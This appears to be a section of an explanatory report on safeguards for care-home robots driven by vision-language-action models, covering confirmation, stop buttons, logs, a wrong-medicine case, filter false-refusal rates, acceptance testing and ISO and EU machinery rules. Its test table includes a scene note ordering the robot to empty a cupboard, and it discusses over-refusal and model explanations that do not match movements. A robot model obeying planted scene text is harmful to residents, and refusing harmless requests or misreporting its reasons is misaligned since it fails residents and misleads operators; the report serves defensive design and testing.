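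### Confirmation, stop controls and logs

Asking a person to confirm is useful for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as handing over medicine or turning on a hob. The question should include information that does not come from the model. If the model has misread a label, the robot's prompt may be "Shall I bring your heart tablets?" while it is holding something else, and the resident will say yes. A photograph of the label would give her a chance to notice the mistake, if she can read it and remembers her prescription.

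A stop command has to bypass the model. If a spoken "stop" joins the token stream, the robot may finish its current one-second chunk of actions first, and at 0.25 metres per second the arm can travel another 25 centimetres. A small separate program can listen for the word, but a physical button is more reliable. Both depend on someone noticing the danger in time.

Logs can show what caused an accident if they include the prompt with its source marks, the images, any text the model wrote, the proposed movement, and the movement after the safety controller changed it. They don't prevent the first accident. In a care home, they also contain pictures of residents in their rooms, so the operator has to protect the logs.

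### The wrong medicine at every layer

Suppose a resident asks for her evening tablets, two similar bottles stand on a tray, and the model chooses her neighbour's.

| Safeguard | What it does in this case |
|---|---|
| Source marks | nothing, since the request is legitimate and both labels are honest |
| Training against unsafe movements | nothing, unless the developer gave this mistake a cost |
| Written rule to check the name on the label | prevents the mistake if the model reads the label and recognises the resident |
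| Action-token mask | nothing, since the command is valid |
| Check of the chunk | nothing, since the path is clear |
| Speed, force and workspace limits | nothing, since the movement is slow and gentle |
| Confirmation | prevents the mistake if an informed person sees the actual label |
| Stop button | helps only if someone notices before she takes the tablets |
| Log | shows staff which tablets she received, so that a doctor can treat her |

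The two safeguards that might work depend on a model or a person reading a label correctly. A locked cupboard that opens only when a scanned code matches the resident's prescription is more reliable. Like SayCan's list of skills, it restricts the interface, but only for one dangerous kind of action. Pharmacy staff would have to keep the prescriptions up to date, and the robot could no longer fetch medicine from a bedside table. It could still take open-ended requests for everything else.

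### False refusals, delay and the acceptance test

Dangerous requests are rare, so even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a robot gets 100 requests a day, and one in 1,000 is dangerous. A filter that catches 90% of the dangerous requests but also refuses 2% of the harmless ones will refuse about two harmless requests a day and stop a dangerous one every 11 days, or about 22 false alarms for each dangerous request stopped. People who see so many false alarms may start to approve everything or switch the filter off.

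Geometric checks are fast, but checks by a language model can take too long to run on every chunk. At 30 milliseconds per token, a 20-token verdict takes 0.6 seconds, which is most of a one-second chunk. Developers could run the language model once per subtask and check individual chunks with faster software. A general model that already supervises a learned policy could check for hazards in the same pass, though it would add the delays of hybrid control.

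Before anyone uses the robot, an acceptance test should cover every kind of prompt and output that the developer permits. The test should pair each dangerous case with a similar harmless one, because otherwise a robot that refuses or fails every task would pass. The table gives examples.

| Permitted input or output | Dangerous case | Harmless twin |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken request | bring a resident her neighbour's tablets | bring her own |
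| Photograph as instruction | a picture of the neighbour's bottle | a picture of her own |
| Demonstration | someone pours cleaning fluid into a cup | someone pours water |
| Text in the scene | a note that orders the robot to empty a cupboard | a sign that warns of a wet floor |
| Speech | the robot names the wrong tablets | it names the right ones |
| Movement | the path crosses a person's arm | the same path with nobody there |

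If a robot makes no dangerous mistake in 300 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below 1%. Testing every combination of four kinds of prompt, two kinds of output and five hazards to that standard takes 4 × 2 × 5 × 300 = 12,000 trials. At two minutes each, that is 400 hours, or 800 if each trial has a harmless counterpart. Each kind of prompt that the developer disables saves a quarter of this time. The tests should use the complete robot with its real controls, and the developer should repeat them whenever the model changes.

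### What current rules require

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, whose third edition dates from February 2025. It covers emergency stops, speed monitoring, software limits on movement and limits on contact force, and the new edition adds cybersecurity. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers how such robots are installed and operated. A factory that connects a VLA to an industrial arm can apply both. Part 1 excludes consumer, healthcare and public service robots, so it doesn't cover the robot in the care home.

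That robot is closer to the scope of ISO's *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), which includes mobile servant robots. In June 2026 its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is binding, and it applies from 20 January 2027. Until then the older Machinery Directive remains in force. Some robots sold for home use may fall under the separate rules for household appliances. For the machines it covers, the regulation requires much of what this section describes:

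- The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operator may change them in a way that could create a hazard.
- Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, which could arguably include misleading signs.
- With some exceptions, the machine needs an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. Releasing it must not restart the machine.
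- Where one control device can trigger several actions, it must display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation.
- Autonomous mobile machines must work in an enclosed, protected area or detect people, domestic animals and obstacles nearby, or do both if the risks require it.

Further duties apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and varying levels of autonomy. Such a machine must stay within its defined task and movement space. Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. Where relevant, the machine must also tell operators what it is going to do and why. A VLA could produce this explanation, but the reasons it gives don't always match its movements. It is unclear whether a model whose weights stay fixed after sale counts as self-evolving.

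The EU AI Act has applied in stages since 2025, but its detailed requirements for high-risk systems don't yet apply to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, prevents most of those requirements from applying to machinery directly. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Few robots may qualify as high-risk even then. *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy, includes the British government's reading of the two conditions. The AI must either serve a safety function or endanger people or property if it fails, and the machine must be of a type that the regulation lists for outside assessment. The government expects relatively few current machines to meet both conditions. A model that chooses the wrong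 medicine could well meet the first, but the robot might not be of a listed type. EUROGIP, a French body that follows European workplace safety, expects in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the practical effect will depend on how the Commission words its new requirements.
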